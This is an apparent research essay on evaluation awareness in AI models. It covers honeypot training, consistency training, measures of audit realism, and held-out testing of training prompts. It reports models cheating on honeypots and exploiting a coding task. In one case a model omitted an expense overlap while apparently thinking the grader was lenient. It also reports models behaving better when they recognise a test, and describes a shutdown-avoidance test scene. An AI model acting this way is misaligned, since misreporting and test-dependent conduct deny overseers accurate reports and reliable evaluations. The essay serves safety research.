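Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested affected behaviour noticeably less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. We would expect this if honeypot training teaches a model to rely on recognising tests, but the evidence is thin. The largest effect on Sonnet 4.5 came from a set of honeypots that Anthropic does not list among its tests of Opus 4.5. On the research sabotage test, which Anthropic used for both models, the rise for Sonnet 4.5 was one or a few cases out of 50.

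The models also differ in size and in much of their training, and Anthropic cautions that it used somewhat different directions and tests for each. Tim Hua (2025), in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, adds that honeypots may not have been the only thing Anthropic removed to reduce awareness. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model, one with honeypots and one without, and suppress the same directions in both.

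Sonnet 4.5's good conduct after honeypot training was also more than a reaction to tests. Even with its awareness of tests suppressed, it misbehaved less on the synthetic honeypots than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under suppression than the final version, so later training seems to have improved its conduct in ways that don't depend on awareness. Recognising a test need not involve deception either, since Anthropic suggests that it might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

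### Awareness that models don't mention

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model mentions tests less often than its recent predecessors. Anthropic says it is unclear why. Using a tool that translates internal activations into short descriptions, it also found cases where an early version of the model was apparently thinking about a grader without mentioning one. In an expense audit, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would point out that two charges overlapped. At the same moment, the tool produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", and the model left the overlap out of its final report.

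Internal awareness of being tested appears to have grown in later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of audits in which internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice: 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit results.

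A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a honeypot, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This lowered the cheating rate of the model Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. Being told about a test is also different from working it out. But the comparison is cheap, and it measures the effect on conduct that cheema found missing. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, yet it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a honeypot.

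None of these results shows which training prompts, if any, caused the awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Train on honeypots, or test with them

Hua argues that a developer who uses synthetic honeypots as tests should not also train on them. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5, which was trained on chats and tested as an agent, relied less on the thought of being tested to remind it to behave well. That would explain why suppressing the thought had little effect.

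But Hua doubts that better training scenes would remove test awareness. During reinforcement learning, a model that realises it is in an alignment test gains information about which actions will earn a reward, however realistic the scene is. Hua therefore proposes consistency training, in which the developer trains the model on scenarios openly labelled as hypothetical, then trains it to act the same way in realistic versions. The model can still notice a test, but this should not change what it does.

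One commenter objects that training a model to respond to a labelled scenario as though the label weren't there may teach it concealment. The model has to read the label, then write reasoning that looks as if it never saw it. It could then learn to hide other facts about its situation, and developers would lose one of their main ways of monitoring it.

The same commenter suggests rewarding only the final action. The model could then write freely about the test, as long as it acted the same way. Another participant doubts this would work, because the model might come to treat every training scene as a test. Its actions in training would then be consistent, so there would be nothing to correct, but it could still act differently in a real situation that didn't look like a test.

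This objection is hard to answer with synthetic data alone, because the "realistic" half of each pair also has to seem real to the model. Rewarding only actions at least avoids directly pressuring the model to hide what it knows. Hua is not very confident in the proposal, and the discussion includes no experiment on it.

### How real synthetic scenes look

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the real transcript as the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would produce a win rate of about 50%.

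In the main experiment, the tested model had to fix code that could not pass one of its tests, and was told not to change the tests. Ordinary audits, in which the auditor model invented everything, had a win rate of 4.6% against real coding sessions. When the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the win rate rose to 32.8%. Less relevant code worked only slightly worse. A developer could use the same materials and measure for training prompts.

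Better materials helped much less in a scene where a model could prevent its own shutdown, because the situation itself was recognisable as a test. The win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone, rose to 15.0% when the researchers rewrote the scenario in more detail, and reached 19.3% with both changes. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, also rated real conversations as less realistic when they contained harmful requests, and in a separate exercise it sometimes confidently labelled ordinary coding sessions as tests.

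Adding detail therefore won't make every dangerous scene convincing. This is a reason to prefer the advice prompts in Anthropic's later training, where a user's dilemma can be serious without being bizarre. For the same reason, models will sometimes suspect a test in real use, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects one would still behave well in some unusual real situations, but not reliably.

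More realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks. Kissane and colleagues warn that a model might change its behaviour only when almost certain which situation it is in. At a win rate of 32.8%, the judge is still right about two thirds of the time. They compared audits with only 25 to 30 real transcripts, and their attempts to make chat audits more realistic failed.

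Newer models are also better at recognising synthetic data. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 5 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of it 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. The next model may therefore recognise a set of prompts as artificial even if today's model does not.

### Testing a prompt design

Developers can use the same four-part plan to test their choice of prompts, whatever their view on how to choose them. They have to settle all four parts before generating the training data.

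Holding out every prompt from some strata tests whether good conduct extends to kinds of situation with no examples in the training data. A random split of prompts is a weaker test because near-copies of the training prompts end up in the test set. Holding out only a few strata can miss failures. If the behaviour fails to carry over to two of 20 strata, holding out three at random has only a 28% chance of including at least one of them. Five training runs that each hold out a different four would test all 20, but would cost five times as much as one run. Even this can't reveal a failure in a kind of situation that the taxonomy omits.

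The developer can sort randomly chosen test prompts into bands by their distance from the nearest training prompt and report the failure rate for each band. The untrained model should answer the same prompts for comparison, because distant prompts may be harder. If the improvement fades with distance, the training set probably needs to be broader. If it doesn't, the money may be better spent on improving the responses.

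With 200 prompts in each band, though, a rise in failures from 5% to 8% would be hard to distinguish from chance. The result also depends on the measure of distance, as it did in the refusal experiment with 47 training prompts, so using at least two measures is worthwhile. A flat curve doesn't show whether failures rise in situations farther away than the farthest test prompt.

A developer can keep one prompt format out of training and use it only for testing. For example, a developer who trains on chats and tasks with tools might reserve messages from other agents. Putting the same requests into both familiar and unfamiliar formats separates the effect of the format from that of the topic. The test should also include harmless tasks, since a model that can't handle the format at all may look safe because it does nothing.

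Good results in one new format don't guarantee good results in the next. The developer will probably also want to train the released model on the reserved format. The earlier result then applies to the training method, and the developer needs another unseen format to test the final model.

It helps to write the held-out set with a different generator, because a model may connect good conduct with the habits of the generator that wrote its training prompts, such as stock names and tidy explanations. To check this, two generators can write prompts from the same scenario descriptions, with only one supplying training data. If the trained model fails much more often on the other generator's prompts, and the untrained model shows no such gap, the training probably depended on style.

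A small gap is weaker evidence, because different language models often write in similar ways and the trained model may recognise both sets as synthetic. Adding some prompts written by people, or built from real code and system prompts, would make the check stronger.

A model that recognises tests could pass all four checks and still behave badly in use. The developer should therefore report how often the model mentions a test, give a realism win rate for the held-out set, and run some prompts with and without a sentence announcing a benchmark. A large difference between the two versions would show that good scores depend partly on the model recognising the test. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test without the sentence.

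The held-out set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between prompt designs. Suppose a developer compares 20 designs on 400 test prompts, and every design has a true failure rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, the best design will appear to fail only about 3% of the time, by luck. Testing the chosen design once on a second held-out set would give an estimate free of this error.
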